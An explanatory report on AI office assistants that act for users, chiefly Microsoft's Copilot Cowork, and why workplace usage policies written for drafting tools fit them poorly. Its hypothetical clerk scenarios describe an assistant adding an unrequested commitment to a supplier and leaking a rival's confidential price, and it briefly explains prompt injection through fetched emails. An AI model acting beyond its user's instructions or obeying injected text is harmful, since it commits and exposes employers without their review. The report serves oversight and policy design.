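# Office assistants that act for their users, and the usage policies written before they could

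## How office assistants moved from drafting to acting

An AI office assistant is a program that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to help with office work such as email, documents, spreadsheets and meetings. The assistants that spread through workplaces from 2023 onward were mostly drafting tools, which return text or analysis and change nothing until a person uses it. In 2026, acting assistants became a standard part of office software. They can send messages, edit files or change calendars for a user, and some start work when an email arrives, with nobody at the keyboard.

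By then, many employers already had a usage policy, a set of rules for how employees may use AI tools, but they had written it for drafting tools. Whether such a policy still makes sense depends on exactly what changed, and one person's working day shows that more clearly than a product announcement.

### Two ways of answering an email

A purchasing clerk at a firm that makes kitchen cabinets might buy hinges, handles and board from about thirty suppliers. She would spend most of her day answering their emails, keeping an order spreadsheet correct and booking calls when a delivery is delayed.

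An office worker with a drafting tool reads a supplier's message, copies it into a chat window and asks for a polite reply. The tool writes one. She changes a line, pastes the text into Outlook and presses Send. Then she opens the spreadsheet and types in the new delivery date herself. If the tool got the date wrong, the error stays in the chat window until she copies it elsewhere. Some drafting tools are built into the mail program and reduce the copying and pasting to a click, but she still has to make that click.

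With an acting assistant she states a goal instead, something like "deal with the hinge supplier's message and keep the order sheet right". What follows depends on the product. The main example here is Copilot Cowork, the acting assistant in Microsoft 365, and the sequence in Microsoft's *Application card* for it runs as follows:

1. Cowork receives an instruction in ordinary language.
2. It plans the steps and loads the "skills" they need. A skill is a packaged capability for one type of work, such as email or Excel.
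3. It carries out the steps, showing progress as it goes.
4. Before a sensitive action, such as sending, posting or scheduling, it stops and shows a preview.
5. It returns its answer and any files for the user to look over.

The fourth step is an action approval, in which the assistant shows the user an intended action and waits for them to allow or cancel it. This may do the same job as the clerk's old habit of reading before sending. But in the drafting loop nothing reaches the supplier unless the clerk acts, whereas in the acting loop the work continues unless the approval feature stops it. Microsoft designed that feature, and settings can alter it.

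### What goes on inside the loop

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text from an enormous number of examples. When given a question, it produces an answer a few characters at a time. It produces only text, so a model alone cannot open a mailbox or move a meeting.

Tool calls get around this. Developers give the model a list of tools with a description of each, such as searching the mail, opening a file, sending a message or creating a calendar event. To use one, the model writes a request in an agreed format, naming the tool and filling in the details (for an email, the recipient, subject and body). Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as more text. The model reads the result, then writes another request or stops. An acting assistant is largely this cycle, repeated as often as the task requires. Microsoft's pricing reflects the cycle, with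 each Cowork task charged according to model use, context retrieval, tool calls and running time.

In that price list and elsewhere, "context" means everything the model reads at once. It includes the maker's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and every email, file and tool result the software has fetched. All of this reaches the model as one long run of text, so the model can mistake the supplier's message for the clerk's instruction. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an assistant obeys text in the material it reads as if its user had written it.

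In the drafting loop, the clerk chose what went into the context by pasting it in. In Cowork, software that Microsoft sells as Work IQ makes most of that choice, because there is generally too much data to select by hand. According to Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of customers' data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and Work IQ exists to find the part relevant to the task and leave out the rest.

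Permissions are an account's rights to open or change particular things. The mail server and the file store enforce them, not the model. Cowork has delegated access, which means it acts with the user's own permissions. A clerk's assistant can open the payroll folder only if she can. If she has access because someone shared the folder carelessly in 2021, the assistant has it too, and can search the folder much faster than she can.

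### Copilot Cowork in 2026

Microsoft unveiled Copilot Cowork on 9 March 2026, according to *Microsoft Debuts Copilot Cowork, Bringing Claude Tech Into Office Workflows* (Ticong, 2026). It had built the assistant with the AI company Anthropic, using the technology behind Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and was testing it with a small group of customers. On 30 March, Microsoft opened the assistant to members of Frontier, its early-access programme. The preview was available only in English and only to people with a paid Copilot licence, according to Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026).

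By 7 May, a university IT department was announcing the assistant to its ordinary users. Duke OIT's *Cowork now available in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) presents Cowork as a way to hand over research, document creation and meeting follow-ups, and to keep projects moving in the background.

Copilot Cowork went on general release for work accounts on 16 June. In *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), Microsoft promised "a completed result, not just a draft or a recommendation". Customers had described it in similar terms. "This isn't about generating content or answers," said Barton Warner, who runs enterprise technology at the investment firm Capital Group, in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft embeds Copilot more deeply* (2026).

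During the preview, Cowork was on by default for most organisations that had joined Frontier and met the other conditions, except in the European Union. At general release, Microsoft switched it to off by default, so an administrator must enable it and decide who gets it. In any organisation that adopted Cowork after June, someone therefore decided to allow an assistant that can act for its users, though that person may not have reviewed the usage policy.

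Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (September 2026) lists what Cowork can do once it is on. In email, it can draft, reply, forward and send, and it can sort messages into folders or delete them. In the calendar, it can create events, add attendees, move events and decline meetings with a message telling the organiser why. It can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, edit existing documents that the user shares with it, reorganise folders and post in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. Cowork can also work outside Microsoft 365. Plugins connect it to other business systems, and some let it change records there. Since the summer, it has also been able to operate web pages through the user's Edge browser.

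In the *Application card*, Microsoft rules out deleting files in its two cloud stores, OneDrive and SharePoint, and warns that Cowork may misread a vague instruction and do something the user did not intend. Microsoft also does not intend Cowork for work that needs guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as financial transactions that bypass approval processes. A purchasing clerk's work can come fairly close to that example, because an email to a supplier can commit the firm to a payment.

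It is harder to say how many people use these assistants, because Microsoft's figures count companies. At the end of the preview, Microsoft claimed more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, as users. By 17 November, the figure in Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) was nearly 80%. A company with one team using the assistant counts the same as a company where everyone has it. The figures do establish that big employers have allowed acting assistants in at least some part of their organizations.

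It has also become harder for users to tell the two kinds of tool apart. In November, Microsoft made Home generally available, a starting screen with a single text box for both its chatbot and Cowork. According to Spataro, the software may recommend moving a complex request from chat to Cowork, and it moves the task if the user agrees. A clerk who has used the chatbot for two years could switch from a tool that drafts to one that acts by accepting a suggestion.

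### Other assistants in the office account

On 2 June, Microsoft (2026) introduced Scout, an "always-on personal agent" that is more independent than Cowork. Users talk to it through Teams, and it works across Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint. According to *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work* (Mitchell, 2026), it can schedule meetings across time zones, prepare materials for them, and block out calendar time for work that is due soon. Microsoft says Scout's desktop program can also act across the user's files, browser and shell, the command line through which a user can run almost any program. Automatic approval is off in the default settings listed in Microsoft's *Get started* guide, so Scout asks before every action. A user or administrator has to turn automatic approval on separately for each capability. Scout came out as an experimental release for Frontier members.

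Scout was the first of what Microsoft called its "Autopilots". By autumn, Autopilot was the name of a separate product. Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, expected it in private preview at the end of September, and it began reaching Frontier customers on 17 November. It runs on Microsoft's computers around the clock and takes goals that can span weeks. One sample goal in Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) is keeping a procurement process on track, and one of the items Autopilot flags for its user is a supplier purchase order with a decision deadline. Scout and Autopilot each have an agent identity, an account or credential that belongs to the assistant rather than to a person, whereas Cowork acts under its user's identity.

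Anthropic's Claude Cowork can reach an office account through a Microsoft 365 connector. In June, Microsoft compared the cost of Cowork with that of its own product, using the same underlying model in both for 125 runs over twelve office tasks, and found its own 30 to 40% cheaper per prompt. The comparison shows that Microsoft regards the two as doing the same sort of work, though a vendor's test of its rival is weak evidence about price. OpenAI had given ChatGPT an agent mode that operates a web browser for its user in July 2025, and Google had opened Workspace Studio, where employees build automations that an incoming email can start, in December 2025.

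### Who starts the work

Acting assistants have three degrees of independence, which differ in how a task starts. At the lowest, the assistant acts on request. A clerk types an instruction and is probably still at her desk when the first preview appears. She can pause Cowork partway through the task or send it a correction.

Scheduled prompts go a step further. The clerk asks for a list of late deliveries, and Cowork produces it every Friday at nine. Microsoft's user guide sets a limit of five scheduled prompts. When the clerk activates one, she can run it immediately, so that she can watch and approve its actions, or leave the first run for the scheduled time, when she may be in a meeting. But she wrote the instruction and chose the time, so little about the start of the run should surprise her.

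An event-driven task, the furthest of the three from drafting, is a standing instruction that starts the assistant when something happens, such as an email arriving. Cowork gained these tasks in July 2026, according to the IT consultancy Braintree's *Copilot Cowork can now watch for you. Here is what that changes*. The user describes in plain words what to watch for, Cowork proposes an automation, and the user confirms it. Microsoft's running release log, *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), lists the possible triggers: a particular sender, a mention of the user's name, a keyword or topic, or the name of an event, across Outlook email, Teams chats and channels, and meetings.

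Now someone other than the user decides when the model runs. That person also supplies part of what the model reads, because the message that starts the run goes into the context. How many people can do this depends on the trigger. A trigger limited to messages from one named contact at the hinge supplier is narrow, but "any email about a delivery" is open to anyone who knows the clerk's address.

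Suggested tasks, a newer feature available to Frontier customers since November, fall somewhere between acting on a request and responding to an event. Cowork draws the suggestions from the user's email, meetings and chats, but it starts a task when the user picks one, so formally it is acting on request.

Starting a task and approving its actions are separate controls, so these degrees do not measure how closely anyone checks the work. A task started by an event can still wait for the user's approval, and a clerk who starts a task herself can tell Cowork to stop asking about similar actions for the rest of the conversation. Microsoft's descriptions of approval in event-driven tasks differ slightly. In the September overview, the user approves each action before it happens. In *What is New in Copilot Cowork*, a Microsoft post about plugins, Cowork prepares a message or a change to another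 system's records and waits. In the release log, ilyagrebnov calls draft-and-approve the default and adds that users "decide how much autonomy each trigger gets". Cowork probably waits for approval by default, and users can loosen that requirement.

### One supplier email

Suppose the clerk has set up an event-driven task that runs when a supplier writes about an order. It drafts a reply, updates the order sheet, and books a call if the supplier asks for one. On a Tuesday, while the clerk is at lunch, the hinge supplier writes that 3,000 of the 4,000 hinges on order 2217 will leave on Friday as planned and the other 1,000 a week later. The supplier also asks to speak on Thursday about the next order.

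The supplier's email matches the trigger, so the software puts it into the context with the clerk's standing instruction and Microsoft's own instructions to the model. The model's first tool call searches her mailbox for the order number and finds the thread where she agreed to the Friday date. A second call opens the spreadsheet and finds one row, which lists order 2217 for 4,000 hinges due Friday. A third reads her calendar and finds that she is free on Thursday at ten. The assistant has only read information so far, and none of these steps is on Microsoft's list of sensitive actions, so it carries them out without waiting for her approval.

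The model then writes a reply that thanks the supplier, accepts the split delivery and proposes ten o'clock on Thursday. It also prepares a calendar invitation to the supplier and an edit that splits the spreadsheet row into two, one for 3,000 hinges this Friday and one for 1,000 the Friday after. On the default settings, it stops here until the clerk responds. When she comes back from lunch, she checks the reply, the two rows and the invitation, and approves them. The task used to take her ten minutes and now takes perhaps one.

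The clerk might want to take a second look at the sentence in the reply that says a split delivery is fine. The supplier had not asked about this, and neither the old emails nor the spreadsheet held the answer, which depends on how many hinges the workshop needs next week. The model wrote the sentence because such replies usually include one like it. A split delivery is fine this time, because the workshop needs 2,500 hinges. But if the clerk had loosened the trigger in September, after a month of approving everything, the supplier would have received that sentence from her address and under her name before she finished lunch.

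## What policies for drafting tools take for granted

Many usage policies require users to check what the tool wrote before they use it, a rule that should have caught the sentence about the split delivery. But if the clerk has loosened her trigger, it is hard to tell whether she has broken that rule, because the assistant used the text and she never did. Such rules from 2023 and 2024 were written with a chat window in mind, where this question could not come up.

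### Where the clauses came from

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and employers began issuing guidance within months. Boston's *Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (Garces, 2023), published on 18 May 2023, encouraged city staff to experiment but asked them to check everything the tools wrote, disclose which model they had used, and keep sensitive information out of their prompts. Two weeks later, the City of Seattle (2023) told its employees to get the IT department's permission before acquiring a generative AI product, check the output, and leave confidential data out.

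The UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023) followed on 29 June, and Harvard's *Initial guidelines for use of generative AI tools* (2023) on 13 July. In November, the Australian Government's *Interim guidance on government use of public generative AI tools* (2023) set two "golden rules" for staff. They should be able to explain and own their decisions, and should assume that anything they typed into a public tool could become public.

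Later policies are more detailed, but their clauses are much the same. In August 2024, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (UW–Madison, 2024) listed the internal reviews that a tool might have to pass before anyone entered non-public data. The University of Vermont's *Staff Usage Guidelines*, which are undated but cite sources from December 2024, set examples of safe prompts beside unsafe ones.

Some of this resemblance comes from copying. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, reviewed the public AI policies of 21 American cities and counties. Route Fifty's *How local governments are keeping AI under control* (2025) reports that the center's researchers found localities had largely borrowed their language from other governments and organisations. The Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government* lists human oversight and accountability as one of the five trends the researchers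 found.

The borrowing may extend to universities. Garces told Boston's staff that technology "does not excuse our judgment nor our accountability". The University of Kansas' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Guidelines* state that technology "does not replace judgement or diminish responsibility", which seems to be adapted from the same sentence. So even when a clause appears in fifty policies, only a few people may have thought it through.

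The most exact counts come from open-source software projects, which are not employers but have a similar problem with people submitting AI-written work. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), 70.5% of the projects' AI policies dealt with human involvement, 53.4% with disclosure and 43.4% with accountability. The most common combination, found in 35 projects, was all three plus a rule on AI-written code. Another 29 projects had only the rule on code.

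### Five assumptions in the wording

The first recurring clause is an instruction to check output before using it. Australian public servants should have someone with the right skills review output "before using it", Harvard wanted a review before publication, and Vermont told staff to treat what the tools wrote as "drafts or suggestions". These rules all depend on a period when the text exists but has had no effect, and on a person who decides when that period ends. They rest on the review assumption, that nothing takes effect until a person has checked it. A drafting tool makes this true automatically, so nobody had to write it down as a software requirement.

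The second clause bars confidential data from the tool. In every version the employee supplies the data, and the verb is "share" in Boston's, "enter" in Harvard's, "put" in the UK's and "input" in Australia's. One of Vermont's unsafe prompts asks for an email to a named student about a grade and mentions the student's essay on Freud. The safe version asks for a general email to a student about arranging a meeting. It protects the student only if the tool has no information beyond the prompt. The clause and the example both depend on the input assumption, which is that the user chooses what the tool reads.

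Policies also require people to use approved tools. Harvard's security office had to assess vendors' AI tools for risk before anyone used them, and UW–Madison's list of reviews includes cybersecurity, data governance, privacy, accessibility and purchasing. Such reviews seem to deal mainly with what happens to data once a vendor has it. After a tool passes, the main remaining limit is the user's own permissions. For example, the University of Kansas' *Data Use and Protection* lets medical centre staff use Microsoft Copilot with confidential data if they sign in with a work account and a data protection feature is active. Neither condition affects which of their files Copilot opens.

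The access assumption is that a tool is safe if it reaches only what its user may reach. This is an inference from how approval works, since these employers did not state it outright. The UK government came closest to doing so, with a general reminder that civil servants should always know what information they have access to and when they may share it, which in effect makes each person responsible for their own access.

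Approving a tool can also remove it from the policy altogether. The law firm Fisher Phillips published a template, *Acceptable Use of Generative AI Tools*, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. It covers outside tools, and a note at the top excludes approved tools that an employer makes available to employees. An employer that adopted the template unchanged and later switched on Copilot Cowork would have no rules for it.

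Disclosure clauses call for labels on work that an AI helped with. One of Boston's sample credit lines names ChatGPT 3.5 as the generator and Santiago Garces as the editor, and the UK government wanted the tool cited in a footnote. Anyone who gets an email from a clerk's account will assume she wrote it unless she adds a label, and she can add one because she knows where the words came from. The clauses therefore rest on the authorship assumption, that an account's holder did whatever the account did. In 2023 this was nearly a fact. The Kansas guidelines generally waive the label for boilerplate in letters, provided someone reviews the text before use, so there the authorship assumption depends on the review assumption.

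The last clause makes users responsible for what they submit. Harvard held people responsible for content they "produce or publish", and Kansas gives users the same responsibility for an AI's mistakes as for their own. Garces compared the tools to autocorrect, which can change a word and with it the meaning, but leaves the writer responsible for the text. The comparison works well for a drafting tool because the writer can reread the changed sentence before sending it, and it would be odd to blame them for a change made afterwards.

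The responsibility assumption is that the user can fairly answer for whatever the tool produced. It depends on the other assumptions, because blaming a clerk for a bad email is fair mostly when she chose the material and read the result. Policies are often vague about what answering for the output involves. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelance work, nearly all of the clients' AI policies mentioned workers' responsibilities, but mostly as procedural steps such as verifying the output. There is a serious argument for leaving responsibility with the user even when the assistant acts. Legal liability is a separate matter.

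### When an assumption fails

Employees often break these rules. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that violated their employer's policies. They also note that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Training or enforcement might reduce such violations, but we can learn little from them about whether the rules are sound.

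An assumption behind a policy clause fails when everyone obeys the clause and the harm it was meant to prevent still happens. Stricter enforcement doesn't help in that case, because nobody has broken the rule.

Failures also differ in when they start, how common they are and whether anyone finds out:

- **Early:** the assumption breaks on the assistant's first day, on default settings, with the user at her desk. A late failure needs something more, such as an event-driven task, a loosened approval or an attacker.
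- **Often:** the harm turns up in a large share of the tasks.
- **Unnoticed:** the harm gives the user, the employer and the recipient no reason to look for it.

Some of an assistant's mistakes are easier to notice than others. If it declines the managing director's meeting by mistake, someone will probably notice within the hour. A wrong date in row 340 of the order sheet may go unnoticed until the hinges fail to arrive, and if the assistant sends a confidential price to a supplier, the employer may never find out. An employer could reasonably worry more about a rare mistake that may never be discovered than about a frequent one that everybody sees.

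### Testing the rule against pasting

The clause against pasting confidential data is fairly easy to test because its purpose is stated. Garces explained that the companies behind the tools might use what people typed, which could accidentally expose private information to others.

Suppose the hinge supplier asks the purchasing clerk whether her firm will accept last year's price for the next order. She types "answer the hinge supplier about the price", which contains nothing confidential. The assistant searches her mailbox for prices, finds a quotation that a rival supplier sent in confidence, and writes a reply mentioning that the firm has an offer 8% lower from that rival. If the reply goes out, it reveals the rival's confidential price to a competitor. The clerk obeyed the clause against pasting confidential data, since she pasted nothing, but the clause doesn't cover data that the assistant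 fetches itself.

On default settings, she would see the reply before it was sent and could delete the sentence. With her drafting tool, she could keep such a sentence out at two points, when she chose what to paste and when she read the result. With the assistant, she can do so only when she reads the result, so a policy that assumed she would both choose the input and review the output now depends on the review alone.

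These clauses may be meant only for public chatbots, since Harvard's rule covers "publicly-available" tools and Australia's covers public ones. An employer that buys an assistant for its staff can settle by contract what the vendor may do with the data. That addresses one of the two dangers, because the contract can stop the vendor from keeping or reusing the rival's quotation. It does nothing to stop the assistant from emailing the price to the wrong person.

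Some employers have not limited the rule to public tools. The University of Virginia's finance office, in *Data Dos and Don'ts for AI* (September 2025), told staff not to upload or paste in emails with private details and not to assume that a tool was private. Zywave's template, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy Sample* (April 2026), requires employees to use approved tools and to enter only public, nonsensitive information. If "enter" includes what an assistant fetches, nobody who follows the template can connect an assistant to a working mailbox. If it means only what people type, the clerk's request complies, but the template does not protect the rival's price.

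The input assumption therefore fails at the first request, when the assistant starts fetching material. Cowork does not ask for approval before it reads an email. The policies offer no evidence on how often fetched material ends up in the wrong place. Such a mistake could easily go unnoticed, though, because the clerk sees a finished reply and has little reason to open every message the assistant read to produce it.

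### What the universities changed for agents

By the end of August 2026, three American universities had published separate guidance for AI agents, the usual name for AI systems that can act. They are Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI*, the University of Kansas' *AI Agents* (last updated in June), and the University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* (updated on 31 August). All three also have general guidance on generative AI, so comparing the two kinds of guidance shows what the universities thought they had to add for agents.

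| University | Added for agents | Kept from the general guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Choose read-only access unless the task needs more; use separate accounts for agents where feasible; require confirmation before external actions; block email sending and calendar changes unless needed and approved | Avoid inputting sensitive data; disclose AI's part in the work; verify results |
| University of Vermont | Give the agent the minimum access and remove it afterwards; approve important actions first; review the agent's activity; beware of prompt injection | Use approved tools; keep sensitive data out of prompts; take responsibility for the result |
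| University of Kansas | Limit permissions; keep agents out of live clinical, HR, finance and research systems; watch agents as they run and stop them if they go astray | Use approved tools; rely on the user to catch mistakes |

The three universities have largely dropped the access assumption. All of them warn that an agent may have the same access as its user, and advise giving it less. Stanford's advice would block two of Copilot Cowork's main functions, sending email and changing calendars, until someone justifies them.

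They have also corrected the review assumption, at least in their written rules. Stanford points out that an agent's failures are not just "bad text", and asks for confirmation before an agent sends messages, publishes, deletes or buys anything. Its general guidance only needed to tell people not to trust the results completely.

The assumption that users put data into the tool themselves has hardly changed. Stanford lists several ways an agent can expose data, including retrieving whole folders instead of one file and writing emails that include confidential details. Directly below the list, it repeats the old advice to avoid inputting sensitive data, although the user input nothing in either case. Stanford's training course *High-Risk Data & AI* likewise aims to teach staff to choose the right tool "before you paste anything". Vermont has moved further, since its checklist covers sensitive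 data in "prompts or workflows" and it warns of prompt injection through documents and web pages.

Stanford and Vermont take opposite approaches to authorship. Stanford recommends separate accounts for agents where feasible, which would make an agent's actions identifiable in a log. Vermont tells staff that an agent's actions "should be treated as actions taken by you". With drafting tools, users did take the actions themselves. Vermont presumably made this an instruction because it is no longer reliably true.

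Users remain responsible for what their agents do, and some of the new guidance makes that responsibility harder to meet. The University of Vermont's companion list, *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots*, says that people must always be aware of what their agent is doing. A clerk cannot do that when an event triggers a task during lunch. The University of Kansas warns that an agent can carry out a mistake "often before you can intervene", but it also asks users to monitor agents closely and stop them immediately if something goes wrong, which works only when users have time to intervene.

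The University of Kansas' guidance on office email is also mixed. Its advisory lists sending incorrect messages among the dangers, but *KU Communicators*, its page for communications staff, calls managing email in Outlook "a particularly good use case for agentic AI".

Harvard has revised its general advice instead of writing a separate page on agents. Its *Best Practices* used to tell users to review AI-generated content, and now tells them to review "content and actions". It also advises them to find out whether a tool can only read information or can send, change and delete it. Users remain responsible for the work either way.

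Convictional's *AI Agent Use Policy* (2025) is stricter. It took effect in February 2025, though the company has evidently revised it since, as the list of approved tools now includes Claude Cowork. Employees may not let an agent act under their identity without approving each action, and they must review each action an agent takes towards a customer. Drafting tools were designed so that a person reviewed their output, and this policy makes that review a rule. A Convictional employee who told an assistant to stop asking before it sent email would therefore break the policy, whereas most of the older policies don't establish that the clerk broke a rule. The drawback is that someone has to be there to approve every message.

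### How many employers have rules for agents

Surveys give a rough idea of how many employers have any AI policy. Canale and Soulis report that in IBM's 2025 study of organisations that had suffered a data breach, only 37% had policies to manage AI or to detect "shadow AI", the tools that employees use without approval. These organisations may be worse prepared than others. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a survey about using ChatGPT at work, compared 224 participants, 121 of whom had employers with no policy on it.

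A policy may also exist without employees knowing about it. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) surveyed 65 people at one software organisation about its AI policy. Forty-one were not aware of any, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and six said they knew it and followed it. These answers don't show whether the organisation had a policy. In another survey, more than a third of American public sector workers were unsure whether their organisation had a formal one, according to *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a post on Coates' Canons, a local government law blog at the University of North Carolina.

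None of these figures measures how many employers have rules for agents. That share can hardly exceed the share with any AI policy, and it is probably much smaller. In September 2026, Coates' Canons was still advising local governments to consider boundaries for agents when they write or update a policy. It added that many had no AI policy to update, and suggested that they start by asking employees whether they already use tools that can act on government systems.

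## The case for leaving the user in charge

An employer whose usage policy never mentions agents may not need a new policy. On one view, the existing rules still work as long as the user approves each consequential action and takes responsibility for the result. The rule "check the output before you use it" would become "check the action before you approve it", and the rest of the policy could stay roughly as it is.

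Microsoft tells users twice in *Get started with Cowork* (2026), a help page for both personal and work accounts, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf." In the application card, it also asks employers to make sure their staff understand this. The University of Vermont, Harvard and the University of Kansas hold users responsible for what their agents do, and the company Convictional requires employees to approve every action an agent takes under their identity.

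Microsoft has an obvious interest in this answer, since it moves the blame from the vendor to the customer's staff. But the universities and Convictional don't sell Cowork, and they reached much the same conclusion.

### Why one person should answer

These documents mostly state the rule without arguing for it, but there are good reasons for it. When an order goes wrong, somebody at the firm has to find out what happened. Many people shape what an assistant does, including the administrator who enabled it, the colleague who shared a folder too widely and the developer of a plugin. Working out each person's share of the responsibility before calling the hinge supplier would keep the supplier waiting a long time. With the user in charge, the firm asks the purchasing clerk. The firm can't hold the assistant responsible instead. For work that affects people, the University of Vermont requires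 a person to review what an AI system produces, on the grounds that nobody can hold the system accountable.

The clerk is usually the best person to ask because she knows how many hinges the workshop needs and which suppliers deliver on the dates they promise. An IT administrator could read the same email and miss a mistake in it.

Responsibility also gives the user a motive to supervise the assistant. If the firm treated the assistant's mistakes as nobody's fault, she would lose little by setting a broad trigger and approving everything unread. A user who expects to have to explain a wrong order has a reason to read the preview and keep the trigger narrow. Whether users with that motive actually catch wrong actions is an empirical question.

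Delegated access also takes less work to run, because the firm has no extra accounts to create or look after. In Microsoft's release log, ilyagrebnov promotes this advantage, promising administrators "No new stack to learn". The phrase refers to security and compliance tools, which largely carry over from the older chatbot. This may be the deciding factor for a cabinet maker with one part-time IT person, since a safer arrangement won't stay safe if nobody has time to maintain it.

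Finally, staff have known the rule since 2023, and Microsoft still uses the same terms for it. The application card tells users to treat Cowork's emails, documents and messages as drafts and to review them before approving. Offices had a version of the rule long before AI. Managers are responsible for the letters they sign, even when a secretary typed them, and few firms have needed a special policy to establish that.

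### How action approval works

All of this depends on the pause before an action, which Microsoft calls Cowork's primary safety mechanism. When an action needs permission, Cowork opens a dialog in the conversation. According to Microsoft's user guide, the dialog shows a full preview of some actions, such as the text of an email or the details of a meeting. For others, it summarizes what Cowork plans to do, and the user can select "Show parameters" to see the technical details. The dialog labels medium-risk and high-risk actions, though the guide doesn't explain how Cowork assigns the levels.

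The user can respond in four ways:

- The action button, labelled Send, Post or Create, allows that one action.
- "Don't ask again", in a menu beside the button, allows the action and skips the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation.
- "Approve All", which appears when several actions are waiting, allows all of them at once.
- Cancel stops the action, and Cowork moves on with the rest of the request.

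"Don't ask again" lasts only until the conversation ends. Microsoft describes this as a way to limit the damage from a permission the user didn't mean to give. The user can see what she has allowed in a side panel. But Microsoft's guide doesn't define "similar", so a clerk who turns off the prompt after a harmless thank-you note may have allowed every email the assistant sends during that conversation, or only further replies to the same supplier.

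Microsoft also tested whether anyone could manipulate Cowork into acting without proper approval. The application card describes the test but gives no results.

### One approval at the clerk's desk

Suppose the hinge supplier's email about order 2217 arrives in a busier week, when the workshop needs 3,500 hinges by Monday. The supplier again offers 3,000 on Friday and 1,000 a week later. The clerk comes back from lunch to the same three requests, to approve the reply, the invitation and the edit to the order sheet.

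The clerk could select Approve All and be finished in a second, but she opens the reply instead. The preview shows the recipient and the full text, including the sentence that says a split delivery is fine. She knows that 3,000 hinges won't be enough, so she selects Cancel, and the supplier receives nothing. The approval does what its supporters want, because it lets the clerk see the mistake before it can do any harm.

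However, she has cancelled only the reply. The invitation and the spreadsheet edit are still waiting for her approval, and if she approves them out of habit, the order sheet will record a split delivery she has just refused. She has to cancel the edit as well, then tell Cowork to ask the supplier for at least 3,500 hinges on Friday. That takes her perhaps three minutes, which is still quicker than doing the whole job by hand.

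### Which actions need approval

The clerk can refuse only the actions Cowork shows her. In its overview, Microsoft promises that "You approve each action before it happens." Further down the same page, in the version from the preview period, Microsoft narrows this to "an important action" and then to "sensitive actions". In the application card, it promises approval only for sensitive actions. *Explore how Cowork works*, a Microsoft training unit, says such actions "typically pause for approval". On its product page, Microsoft mentions a pause before "making a big update" but doesn't define "big".

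Microsoft gives examples of actions that need approval in several places, and the examples differ:

| Action | Do Microsoft's lists of examples include it? |
|---|---|
| Sending an email or a Teams message | Yes, consistently |
| Scheduling a meeting | Most do |
| Declining or rescheduling a meeting | A few do |
| Editing a file | Several do, but others leave it out |
| Deleting emails or sorting them into folders | None does |
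| Searching and reading emails, files and calendars | None does |

The approval rules are least clear for editing a file. One list in the application card covers sending, posting and scheduling, and another adds modifying files. Microsoft's preview FAQ and its March notice to administrators both include modifying files, and the notice also includes moving them. The August help page says Cowork asks permission before "writing files". The clerk's edit to the order sheet therefore probably needs her approval, but she can't be sure that a change to a single date does.

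The assistant can search, read and prepare a draft without the user's approval. Some background operations, such as running scripts, don't appear as individual steps, so a user who watched the whole task would still miss them.

It is less clear whether Cowork asks before it deletes or sorts email. It can do both, and no list mentions either, but the lists only give examples, so an omission doesn't prove that Cowork acts without asking. Microsoft does describe a detailed approval card for Outlook mail rules, which sort future messages automatically. An employer could find out in ten minutes with a test mailbox. The test would be worth the time, because a user who never saw a supplier's warning about a late delivery wouldn't know to look for it.

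### Approval while the user is away

Scheduled and event-driven tasks are the hardest case for this position, since the user may not be there to approve anything. For scheduled tasks, Microsoft says that Cowork "may ask for required approvals during setup", so that the task can later run unattended. A clerk might agree in March that Cowork can email late suppliers every Friday. In June it sends one of them a message she has never seen, relying on the approval she gave three months earlier for that type of email.

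Event-driven tasks default to the more cautious draft-and-approve mode. In the release log, ilyagrebnov doesn't list the other levels of autonomy users can choose or say whether an administrator can limit them.

It is less clear what happens when Cowork asks for approval and nobody answers. A task that is waiting for its user has the status "Needs user input", so an unanswered request presumably just waits. Microsoft doesn't state in its user guide, help page or release log how long the request waits, whether it expires, or whether the user gets an alert. Waiting is the safe outcome, but if the hinge supplier needs an answer by two o'clock and the clerk is in a meeting until three, the reply goes out late. After this happens a few times, she will be tempted to let the trigger send replies without her approval.

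The conversation limit on "Don't ask again" may also be weaker for scheduled tasks. *I tried setting up scheduled tasks in Copilot Cowork* (Keema, July 2026), a post on a Japanese IT company's blog, describes the setup screens. Each run starts a new conversation by default, but the user can choose to continue the same one. If "Don't ask again" works there as it does elsewhere, a permission given during one run could still apply in later runs. Neither Keema nor Microsoft says whether it does.

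Keema also set a task for 08:00 and found its next run listed for 17:00 Japan time. The cause may have been a time-zone error, and Keema couldn't tell whether other users would have the same problem. Someone who schedules a task for the start of the day so that she can approve its actions should check when it will run.

### What has to be true for this to work

Leaving the user in charge of an action makes sense if she sees it, understands it and can refuse it in time. The reply about the split delivery meets these conditions. Other actions meet them less well, and an employer can fix only some of the problems.

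The clerk doesn't see the assistant's searches, and she no longer sees actions she has exempted from approval. A written rule can restrict those exemptions. Convictional's policy already does, and the University of Vermont forbids unsupervised actions that involve sensitive data, money or system changes. Under either rule, the clerk could not let a trigger send replies that commit the firm to a purchase. An employer that wants to keep the user in charge therefore has to ban some of the product's conveniences, including the ones that save the most time.

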